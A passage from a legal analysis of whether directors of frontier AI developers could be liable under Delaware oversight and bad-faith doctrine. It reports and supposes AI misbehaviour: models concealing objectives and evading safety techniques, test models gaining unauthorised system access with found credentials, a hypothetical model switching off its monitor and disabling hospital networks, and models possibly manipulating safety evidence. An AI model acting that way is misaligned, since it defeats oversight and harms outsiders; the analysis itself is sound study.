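The size of a business line therefore matters mostly as evidence of the directors' state of mind. It matters more when shareholders allege that the board had no reporting system, because they must first show that the risk was central enough to need one. It matters less when they allege that the board ignored a warning, because the warning shows that the directors knew of the risk.

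### A model built into every product

Stanford Law School argues that having many products can increase a company's exposure, because a failure in a self-improving AI system could damage all of them at once. On this view, a diversified company cannot dismiss such a failure as a loss limited to one product.

The same reasoning could apply to an ordinary model that a company builds into its search engine, email and advertising tools. Suppose somebody uses the model to attack a power grid, and a court orders the company to withdraw it. A start-up would lose its chatbot, while Alphabet might have to remove the model from most of what it sells.

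The number of products a failure affects does not determine whether it is catastrophic. If an update makes a model less accurate, all the products that use it get worse, but the loss is an ordinary commercial one. If a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen, thousands of people may die while the company's search engine and advertising system work normally. The catastrophe would affect the whole company through its consequences, such as lawsuits, orders to withdraw the model and a loss of public trust. A company also has a better case that the damage was local if it can quickly return its products to an older model.

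### Duties that ignore the rest of the business

The plaintiff's stronger argument is that the law binds a developer regardless of what else it sells. California's SB 53 imposes heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting all the revenue of the developer and its affiliates. Meta's advertising income is therefore enough to make it a large developer if it trains a model covered by the Act.

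However, a legal duty does not by itself make a subject mission-critical. A company of Walmart's size has to obey thousands of rules, and its directors cannot personally monitor them all. UPS's directors won their case even though UPS had made a specific agreement with New York. Walmart's agreement mattered more partly because the DEA was the main regulator of its pharmacies and could take away the licences they needed. A frontier developer's safety framework resembles that agreement, but California has no licence to withdraw. The Act's maximum fine is $1 million, and Alphabet took in that much revenue about every 80 seconds in 2025.

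The duties under SB 53 also stay with the company that trained the model. Amazon does not become the developer of Anthropic's models by selling access to them, and neither does Microsoft by selling access to OpenAI's. Shareholders of either company could use the Act most directly if that company had trained its own frontier model. Microsoft's shareholders would face a further difficulty because Washington State law governs their claim, and a court applying it could follow the Delaware decisions but would not have to.

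### Shareholders, assets and attention

All four companies are publicly traded, so many pension funds and other investors could bring a derivative suit. In the Walmart case, the plaintiffs included funds for Ontario carpenters and for Detroit police officers and firefighters. Investors can also ask for board records. Tian (2026) argues in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* that board minutes would show whether directors of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, had asked about a customer suspected of helping China evade export controls. Nvidia has said its own review found no evidence that its chips were diverted.

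Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, but this does not prevent a derivative suit and may sometimes help one. At Walmart, where the Walton family controlled about 47.5% of the votes, Laster doubted that the chief executive could fairly decide whether to sue a family member, partly because his job depended on the family. This argument is harder to make about outside directors, particularly since Delaware's 2025 amendments.

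Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, so a large company's assets help a plaintiff only indirectly. Alphabet's wealth makes it an attractive target for injured outsiders, and their claims could produce the corporate loss that a derivative suit requires. A large company is also more likely to survive the incident. Walmart paid a $3.1 billion settlement and kept operating, whereas a smaller developer might go bankrupt.

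The best defence that diversification offers directors is probably that their board has many demands on its time. Laster called time and attention "scarce commodities" and accepted that directors may properly decide not to set up a reporting system for a particular risk. That decision becomes harder to defend as evidence grows that the risk has become a central compliance matter. Past a "tipping point", still having no system can support a claim. For a large company that trains frontier models, a plaintiff could reasonably argue that this point came no later than January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Directors could more easily defend having given the subject little attention in 2022.

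Assigning AI to a board committee makes it easier for directors to show that an oversight system exists. Microsoft has given its board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversight of responsible AI. Alphabet agreed in a 2025 settlement to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Both remits are broad, which limits the time each committee can give to catastrophic AI risk.

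A committee also depends on reports from the company's divisions. AmerisourceBergen's audit committee was responsible for compliance, but according to the complaint it received no reports on the syringe programme. An AI laboratory with its own managers and safety staff could become just as isolated within a large company. In the AmerisourceBergen case, a report that a division was outside the compliance system counted as a red flag. A similar report about an AI laboratory could put directors on notice before any of its models caused harm.

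## What if the board knew the risk and accepted it?

An oversight claim fits directors who never looked for a danger or who ignored it. Directors of a frontier developer may argue instead that they studied the danger, weighed it against the benefits and decided to go ahead. Delaware judges usually protect such a decision, even if it ends in disaster, unless the directors knew that going ahead meant breaking the law.

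### Why judges don't second-guess a gamble

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors making a decision "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the directors had a personal stake in the outcome or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If the company has an exculpation clause, directors don't owe damages for gross negligence alone, so a shareholder seeking damages from disinterested directors has to prove bad faith.

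A court has no judgment to respect if the board never considered the danger, but if the board did, a judge who holds the directors liable has to decide that the gamble was a bad one after it has already failed. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery said this was almost impossible to do properly, and pointed to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once it has happened. A huge loss doesn't prove that anyone misjudged the odds, because a board can estimate a small risk correctly and be unlucky. The problem is worse for catastrophic AI risk, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check a board's estimate against.

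Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on securities backed by subprime mortgages, or home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Its shareholders said the directors had ignored years of warnings, including a falling housing market, a sharp rise in foreclosures, bankrupt lenders and losses at rival banks. Chandler replied that these were mostly public signs of a worsening market. They might be evidence of bad decisions by the directors, but not of wrongdoing inside Citigroup. The bank also had an audit and risk committee, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The shareholders argued that the committee's financial experts should have known better, but Chandler held that expertise does not raise the standard, although what a director understands is relevant to bad faith. On this reasoning, neither open letters from worried AI researchers nor a safety expert on the board would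 help a plaintiff much.

In 2011 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit claiming that the directors of Goldman Sachs had paid employees to take too much risk. The bank spent between 36% and 48% of its net revenue on pay each year from 2007 to 2009. The shareholders argued that employees collected bonuses when large bets succeeded, while shareholders bore the losses when they failed. Vice Chancellor Glasscock held that legal but risky trades are not red flags. He left open whether directors have any duty to monitor business risk, but said that such a duty could not let a court review a board's view of "the appropriate amount of risk". A court would probably also dismiss a complaint that an AI developer encourages its researchers to rush by paying them in shares.

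If such a duty exists, Glasscock wrote in a footnote, a shareholder would have to prove that the directors consciously failed to set up any system for monitoring risk, or consciously disregarded signs that employees were taking "facially improper" risks, rather than risks that merely look "bone-headed" afterwards. At a frontier developer, that might mean that the directors heard that staff were running a dangerous model without controls the company itself considered essential, and did nothing.

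### Breaking the law for profit

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The owner, Massey Energy, had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a 2006 fire that killed two workers at another of its mines. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, believed he knew more about mine safety than the regulators. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents to ignore instructions to do anything except "run coal", though he wrote days later that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. Regulators recorded more violations at Massey's mines in 2009 than in 2008.

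Massey's shareholders sued the directors and also asked the court to block the company's sale to a rival. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine refused to block the sale but thought the claims against the directors would survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware's statute permits companies to pursue only "lawful business" by "lawful acts". A director who knowingly causes the company to break the law is therefore disloyal to it, however profitable the violation. Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The directors answered that they had discussed safety and that, on some measures, Massey's record was about average for the industry. Strine compared this defense to a child telling his parents that all the other kids are getting caught shoplifting too.

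This theory matters for frontier developers because the business judgment rule, which normally protects directors' cost-benefit decisions, would not protect a decision to break the law for profit. A developer might earn far more by ignoring California's SB 53 than it would pay in fines, but directors who knowingly chose to pay the fines would still be acting in bad faith.

The plaintiff still has to prove what the directors knew. Strine wrote that the claims would fail if Massey's directors had tried in good faith to run the mines lawfully, even if they had not succeeded. He also thought it would be difficult at best to prove that any particular independent director had acted culpably, since outside directors have less reason than managers to put profit ahead of the law. No court tried the question. The sale went through, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims because the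 plaintiffs no longer held Massey shares, according to Justia's case summary, *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). Strine's opinion is therefore an early assessment of the evidence, although Glasscock repeated its principle in the Goldman Sachs case.

Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, treats knowing illegality as a separate theory from failed oversight. In a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, he lists four forms of corporate bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failed oversight, and waste, which means giving away company assets for so little that no reasonable person would make the trade. The separation helps a plaintiff because, if the directors themselves approved a violation, it doesn't matter how good the company's reporting system was. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rhee on a Theory of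 Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), Rhee describes bad faith as an "anti-evasion principle" that catches misconduct the duties of care and loyalty would otherwise miss.

Other writers find the concept less clear. David Yosifon of Santa Clara University calls its meaning "elusive in theory, doctrine, and practice" in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Yosifon on Escaping Bad Faith*, 2026). Tian (2026) argues in *Corporate boards' loss of faith in Delaware's elusive new 'good faith' contrivance* that, after a recent ruling involving the internet company Cloudflare, no checklist or process can guarantee that a court will find good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in November 2026 to hear an appeal in that case, according to a headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog.

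### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization". Several warnings concern misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine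 that work, introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models or operate outside the company's controls. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic cautions that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

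The company also admits that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Four Anthropic models have already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

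### Knowledge or informed acceptance?

A plaintiff would use Anthropic's S-1 to prove that its directors knew the risk. Federal law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the filing. Like the AmerisourceBergen directors who had signed annual reports, Anthropic's directors would struggle to deny knowing what the S-1 discloses, including that a model might deceive the people testing it.

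But most of the warnings are general, like the market signals in the Citigroup case. Knowing that AI might cause a catastrophe isn't the same as knowing of something unlawful at the company. The four break-ins are more useful to a plaintiff because they are specific events. But computer-crime laws generally require intent, which would be hard to show for a test that went wrong by accident. If the directors learned that the tests kept breaking into other organisations' systems and let them continue unchanged, their position would start to look more like that of Massey's directors.

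The defence would use the same pages to show that the board understood the risk and accepted it, but they are weak evidence of that. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from investors who might later claim that it hid something, so they have good reason to list anything that could go wrong. A list of dangers does not show whether the directors considered delaying a particular model, or what they thought the company would lose by waiting. Board minutes would be much better evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks the company plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. If he is right, the filing is even weaker evidence that the directors understood the full risk.

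Investors who buy shares after reading such a warning may find it hard to claim that the company deceived them, but their purchase does not release the directors from their duties to the company.

### Three boards and one danger

Suppose that a large frontier developer has finished a new model. In internal tests the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and the safety team estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a serious incident within a year. The company releases it. Some months later the model disables the networks of several hospitals, and the company pays $4 billion in settlements. The board could have behaved in any of these ways:

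- **It never asked.** No committee was responsible for safety, the subject never came up at meetings, and the test results stayed with managers.
- **It took a lawful gamble.** The directors heard from the safety team at two meetings and read a dissent by its head. They considered a six-month delay, concluded that rivals would overtake the company, ordered extra monitoring and approved the release. The company followed its published safety framework and filed every report the law required.
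- **It knowingly broke the law.** The directors received the same briefings, plus a memo from the company's chief lawyer. The framework promised a working shutdown control before any release, and the control was not ready. Releasing the model would therefore violate SB 53. The fine could not exceed $1 million, whereas a delay would cost $500 million in revenue, so the directors approved the release.

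Shareholders have a viable claim against a board that never asked about the risk. They could rely on the Blue Bell ruling and on SB 53's requirement that safety staff's reports reach the directors.

The claim against the lawbreaking board is stronger still. The memo shows that the directors knew of the violation, and their comparison of the fine with the revenue shows why they went ahead. But if the lawyer had written only that the release might violate the Act, the directors could say they honestly believed it was lawful. They could also have released the same model lawfully by first openly dropping the promise of a shutdown control, since SB 53 lets a developer loosen its framework. A plaintiff might call that an evasion, in Rhee's sense, but a court would probably hesitate to find bad faith in using an option the Act provides.

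The hardest case for a plaintiff is one where the board knowingly accepted a lawful risk, because nearly every fact that proves the directors knew of the risk also proves they were diligent. The briefings show that a reporting system existed, and the extra monitoring shows that the directors responded to the warning. The company broke no law. The plaintiff can argue only that a 1% chance was too high, and under the Goldman Sachs ruling a court can't decide that.

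The plaintiff would have to challenge the directors' honesty instead, for example by showing that they had already settled on the release and held the meetings for show, or that they wanted to raise the share price before selling their own stock. Real indifference would count too. In the Disney case of 2006, reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that bad faith includes a "we don't care about the risks" attitude. A board that hears of a 1% chance of disaster and moves on without discussion is therefore at greater legal risk than one that debates it for two hours and reaches the same decision.

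### Can directors gamble the company itself?

A civilization-scale event could destroy the company, kill its shareholders and wipe out everything else they own, so it seems odd to say directors can accept that risk for the company's benefit. Chancellor Allen's defence of risk-taking in the Caremark case relied on investors being diversified, but diversification doesn't protect them from an event that destroys all their companies at once.

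Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of destroying the company. The company's expected gain is 0.99 × $100 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $89 billion. Now suppose the same disaster would also wipe out $100 trillion of shares in other companies. For investors who own the whole market, the expected result is 0.99 × $100 billion − 0.01 × $101 trillion, a loss of $911 billion, not counting the lives lost.

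Delaware judges would use the company's figure. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed a Meta shareholder's argument that directors should manage the company for the benefit of diversified investors' whole portfolios. The directors' task is to promote the value of their own company. Delaware courts set no limit on the chance of failure a board may accept, and companies often stake their survival on one product, as Clovis did on its cancer drug. A claim of waste would not change this, because the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated in the Goldman Sachs opinion that a transaction is not waste even if it later looks "unreasonably risky". The court reasoned that any other rule would discourage boards from taking sensible risks.

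The prospect of total destruction can help the defence. Strine saw "a fair amount of tension" in the idea that Blankenship planned to make money by knowingly risking the mine that produced it. Directors of an AI developer would lose their company and perhaps their lives in a catastrophe, so a judge may infer that they thought one very unlikely. That inference is weaker if an insider has estimated the risk as high. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a director, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. However, his estimate covers AI as a whole, and he could say that less careful companies would build the same systems if Anthropic stopped. That belief suits a company that wants to carry on, but a court is unlikely to call it irrational.

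Anthropic's legal form changes the argument only slightly. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A shareholder could argue that no honest balancing permits a risk of extinction. But under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy their duties when their balancing decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. This standard is nearly as deferential as the business judgment rule. The shareholder's argument probably succeeds only against directors who thought destruction was likely and could not name any benefit to the company that might justify the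 risk.

### A stricter duty to be informed

Some scholars would let directors decide how much risk to take but expect them to be better informed. Geneviève Helleringer and Florian Möslein argue that boards should have a heightened duty to inform themselves as AI tools become available to them. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, ask whether courts should still defer to directors who rely on AI systems they do not understand. They conclude that deference is defensible only where directors' oversight is "substantive, contextual, and institutionally traceable". They expect that directors will need to be technically literate and look for risks in advance, and they worry that the paperwork required by the EU's AI Act could replace judgment. They say they are reinterpreting existing duties, not proposing new ones. They write about companies that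 use AI for tasks such as hiring and lending, not about boards that accept a catastrophic risk.

Their concern still applies to a frontier developer in one respect. If models do a growing share of the safety research, a briefing about a model may depend on work that models did. Directors who know that a model can conceal its objectives have good reason to doubt a clean test result. A stricter standard might require them to commission an outside evaluation, or to ask how much of the evidence came from a model. The current rule requires them only to consider the material information reasonably available. If nobody can measure alignment reliably, a board that is told so and goes ahead is still legally informed.

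A stricter standard would also do little for a shareholder seeking damages, because an exculpation clause protects directors who carelessly asked too few questions. The shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew their information was inadequate and deliberately chose not to get more, which is already bad faith under the existing test.

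## Do safety frameworks and committees protect directors?

A safety framework and a board committee that uses it protect directors well against the claim that they had no oversight system. They offer less protection once the board has received a specific warning that nobody has dealt with. Boeing's directors won in 2026 largely because their safety committee had done its work. In 2020, an audit committee that did very little failed to protect the directors of Kandi Technologies, an electric-vehicle company.

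### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers the company's models pose, the safeguards in place and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will release. The board receives their decision afterwards, along with the report and staff criticisms of it.

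Anthropic's directors have to approve the report themselves only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose much of the danger anyway. In that case, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the board, must approve it too. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The board gets a quarterly update on these, and prompt notice if the company substantiates one that involves a material safety risk.

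*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee. The scaling policy does not assign that committee any release decisions, but this matters less than it seems because a Delaware board can overrule its chief executive regardless of company policy.

At OpenAI, a board committee has more direct power. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, whose last known update was in April 2025, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each model, and the company's leaders accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee can halt a release and is part of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that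 it had delayed some releases. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval of safety plans to internal bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and assigned no decisions to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's directors therefore depend on managers to pass warnings up.

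### Why the door-plug suit failed

The best evidence of how a court would treat safety frameworks and committees is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). The case concerned a door plug that blew out of a Boeing plane because four bolts were missing. Boeing's workers had removed the bolts to repair some rivets and never put them back, and nobody inspected the work or recorded the removal. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Regulators capped Boeing's production and later listed 97 alleged breaches of their rules.

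By then Boeing had a safety committee, which it had created to settle the shareholders' suit over the 737 MAX crashes. The committee consisted of independent directors, many with engineering or aviation experience, and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The shareholders could hardly claim that the directors had no oversight system, so they devoted 95 pages of their complaint to the reports it had produced for the board, which they presented as red flags.

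Zurn refused to turn detailed reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". In November 2026 the law firm Sidley published a post with almost the same words in its headline, according to a list of headlines on CLS Blue Sky Blog. The post is almost certainly about the same ruling.

A report is a red flag only if it shows directors that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. Many of Boeing's reports were about ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Others described safety problems unrelated to the missing bolts, such as debris left inside aircraft.

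The directors had learned from the reports closest to the accident that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of corrective action. That was too little, because the complaint did not show that they knew any of the letters or notices concerned missing records of removed parts.

The ruling is most generous to directors on problems that managers were already working on. Boeing's employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The problem stayed about as common from 2021 to 2023, and the audit committee received a report that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Because managers had studied the causes, trained staff and changed procedures, Zurn saw this as a risk they were still addressing, not a signal that the board had to step in. She relied partly on a 2023 Delaware Court of Chancery opinion on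 claims that McDonald's directors had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. Under that opinion, courts presume that directors choose their response to a red flag in good faith.

Suppose a frontier developer's safety staff report every quarter that its models evade monitoring in some tests. Each time, managers present a new plan, but the rate of evasion doesn't fall. The directors would probably avoid liability on Zurn's reasoning, at least while the plans looked serious. If the eventual disaster were a biological attack, the reports about monitoring might not count against them at all.

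The shareholders also argued that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely or lawfully, and compared the board to Massey's. Zurn replied that production targets are business decisions, and that the complaint itself showed Boeing postponing them when problems appeared. A court would probably treat a frontier developer's release dates the same way. The releases that OpenAI's committee delayed could therefore help its directors in a later suit, even one about a model that they allowed to be released on schedule.

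Before the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the case as a chance to impose stricter liability on a company that reforms after misconduct and then fails again. Zurn instead applied the usual test. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that detailed reports of serious, recurring risks do not by themselves establish bad faith. A developer that had already had one AI incident would therefore not face a stricter standard after a second, but the first would make it harder for its directors to claim they had not understood the danger.

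This is a trial court's ruling, though Zurn was already a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court when she issued it, as noted in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose firm defended Boeing. The Walmart case limits how far other boards can rely on the ruling, because a plan protects directors only if they can believe it will work. Walmart's directors also heard about a compliance problem and a plan to fix it, but the plan was underfunded and expected to take years.

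### Relying on officers and experts

Few directors can judge for themselves whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on outside experts if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. A director may therefore accept the safety team's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong.

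In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's pay, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a shareholder could overcome this protection by showing, for instance, that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, that they didn't rely in good faith, or that the company chose the expert carelessly. A director who reads a reassuring report and then learns from its author that the tests were unreliable can no longer rely on the report in good faith.

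Directors' reliance on a safety report is harder to defend when models did much of the analysis behind it. Anthropic's own policy recommends taking seriously the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence in such cases. Directors who approved that policy would struggle to justify accepting a model's assessment of itself without further checks. The statute also covers reliance on officers, employees, committees and any "other person" with expertise, and a model is probably none of these. Directors would have a stronger defense if a named employee had checked the analysis and presented it as their own.

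### A committee that existed mainly on paper

Kandi Technologies is based in China but was a Delaware corporation when its shareholders sued. In 2014 it disclosed that its financial controls were weak, including those over transactions with insiders and their associates. Three years later it announced that it would have to correct nearly three years of accounts. Its oversight looked respectable on paper, with an audit committee, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor.

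In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster called these the "trappings of oversight" and allowed the claim to proceed. According to the complaint, the audit committee met only when federal securities law required it to, held short meetings and regularly overlooked important issues. The shareholder had asked for the company's records and received very few. Laster inferred that any minutes the company had not produced did not exist, and that the committee had not done the work they would have described. As in the Blue Bell case, this was a ruling on allegations only.

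A safety committee at an AI company would look much like Kandi's if it met twice a year, listened to a presentation and approved whatever managers proposed. Its charter and its members' qualifications would not do much to protect the directors. The useful evidence would be minutes that show directors asking about a failed test, setting a deadline for an answer and checking at the next meeting that they had received it.

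A committee created for model safety would protect directors against an AI claim better than one whose charter covers "risk and compliance." Sidley's *The In re: Boeing Decision* (2021) explains that having an audit committee responsible for risk in general did not help Boeing's directors in the 737 MAX suit.

### How a framework can count against the board

A plaintiff can measure a company's conduct against its published safety framework, but a breach is stronger evidence if the law requires the framework. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI likewise wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and European law, and keeps its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go further than the law requires. Breaking the document written to comply with SB 53 violates that law, while breaking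 the voluntary one may embarrass the company without being unlawful. After the SolarWinds case, a breach that isn't unlawful is much weaker evidence of bad faith.

In its statutory framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, and its judgement of whether a model has become more dangerous is partly "holistic". A plaintiff could probably do more with OpenAI's less prominent promise to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. If one of those conditions occurred and the directors heard about it, they could not easily dismiss the warning as a general risk, because the company had already identified that condition as a reason to reconsider.

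Developers can reduce this exposure by promising less. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. OpenAI had loosened its framework a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

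Neither change shows that lawyers were trying to protect directors. Anthropic's stated reason is that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But the effect on a lawsuit is the same whatever the motive, because a company can hardly breach a commitment it has withdrawn.

Frameworks also create records. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy is more than 100 pages long. The company promises to show the complete version of each report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might later be a witness. The directors receive both the report and the internal criticism of it, so they would find it hard to deny knowing about a weakness that staff had described in either.

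Shareholders may also be able to get these documents. Amendments in 2025 narrowed their right to inspect company records, and Sidley describes a recent case in which a shareholder obtained little more than a list of the company's owners and a few board-level materials. But a risk report that managers sent to the board is much closer to board-level material than an engineer's messages are.

A company's record of its own small failures can help the directors' defence. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. A judge is unlikely to infer bad faith from a three-day delay that the company found and disclosed itself. Bad faith would be easier to infer if the board repeatedly received reports that the tests were inadequate and the directors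 never asked anyone to improve them.

The framework may also expose a company to suits over what it has said publicly about safety. Boeing's investors brought such a suit in federal court, and it survived a motion to dismiss in 2024. Zurn treated that issue as separate from whether the directors had failed in their oversight, because a company can describe its oversight misleadingly even if its directors are acting in good faith. The investors have since suffered a major setback on appeal, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

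### Paperwork and safety

Boeing's safety committee met 23 times but did not prevent the bolts from being left out. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, described the general problem in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Courts and regulators reward companies for having compliance programmes, but can observe the programmes much more easily than their effects. Companies can therefore gain legal protection from codes, training and committees that do little to prevent misconduct, and this may cost less than changing how people work.

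*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of breaking workplace safety law. Companies whose programmes had more of the recommended features did not break the law less. However, some companies may adopt a programme because their safety record is poor, which would hide any benefit.

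Other research suggests that the kind of structure matters. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly used three decades of data from more than 700 American workplaces to test programmes meant to bring more women and black employees into management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for results worked better than training managers about bias, which did little. Workplace diversity is very different from AI safety, but the finding suggests that a committee with a specific job would work better than a general statement of principles.

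Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of both procedure and substance. Roughly once a year, an outside firm is to review the company's "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts must examine the substance of a risk report only if the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the second condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review at any time.

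Sharma proposes tests that would be harder to satisfy with documents alone. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost and whether the company could afford it. Anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release, and would face consequences for bypassing the rules. Delaware law doesn't require these steps, but directors who took them would have good evidence that they acted in good faith, and would find out whether they could actually stop a release.

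The main argument for safety frameworks and committees is that they get information to directors. An oversight claim based on warnings depends on what directors knew, and they often know only what a procedure requires someone to tell them. The slides at Clovis and the memo at Walmart became the shareholders' best evidence because managers had shown them to directors. Directors who expect to be judged on such documents have a reason to read them. Boeing's committee may also have helped the company react faster. It met within a day of the blowout and twice more in the following week, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection that month.

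But the same rules give managers a reason to keep reports vague. Boeing's directors escaped one allegation because they had heard about the regulator's letters but not what they were about. A manager who wanted to protect the board could write every summary that vaguely. Directors who deliberately kept themselves ignorant would be acting in bad faith, but a shareholder would have trouble proving it from such summaries. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending the board its staff's objections along with the risk report, though the objections usually arrive after the chief executive has decided.

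## What if the harm falls on outsiders?

Shareholders who prove that a board knowingly ignored its own safety reports still can't recover damages unless the company lost something as a result. An AI disaster would mainly hurt people with no connection to the developer, and their injuries count in an oversight suit only as far as they cost the company money. In the Caremark case, Allen said shareholders would also have to show that the board's failure caused the company's loss, though he noted that the directors might instead have to disprove this.

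### Who owns the claim

Delaware's test for who owns a claim comes from a lawsuit over a delayed buyout. In 2000 the bank Credit Suisse was buying out the minority shareholders of Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, an investment bank, for $90 a share. The two companies agreed to postpone the closing by 22 days, and two shareholders sued the directors over the interest they had missed.

Chief Justice Veasey (2004), in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette*, agreed that the complaint failed, because the shareholders had no right to the money until the deal closed. But he threw out the old test, which asked whether a shareholder had suffered a "special injury", and replaced it with two questions:

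- Who suffered the alleged harm, the company or the suing shareholders individually?
- Who would receive the benefit of any recovery or other remedy?

A claim belongs to shareholders only if they can win it without showing that the company was injured, and oversight claims don't meet that condition. If a disaster costs a developer $10 billion, its shares fall because the company is poorer, so the claim belongs to the company, which receives any damages.

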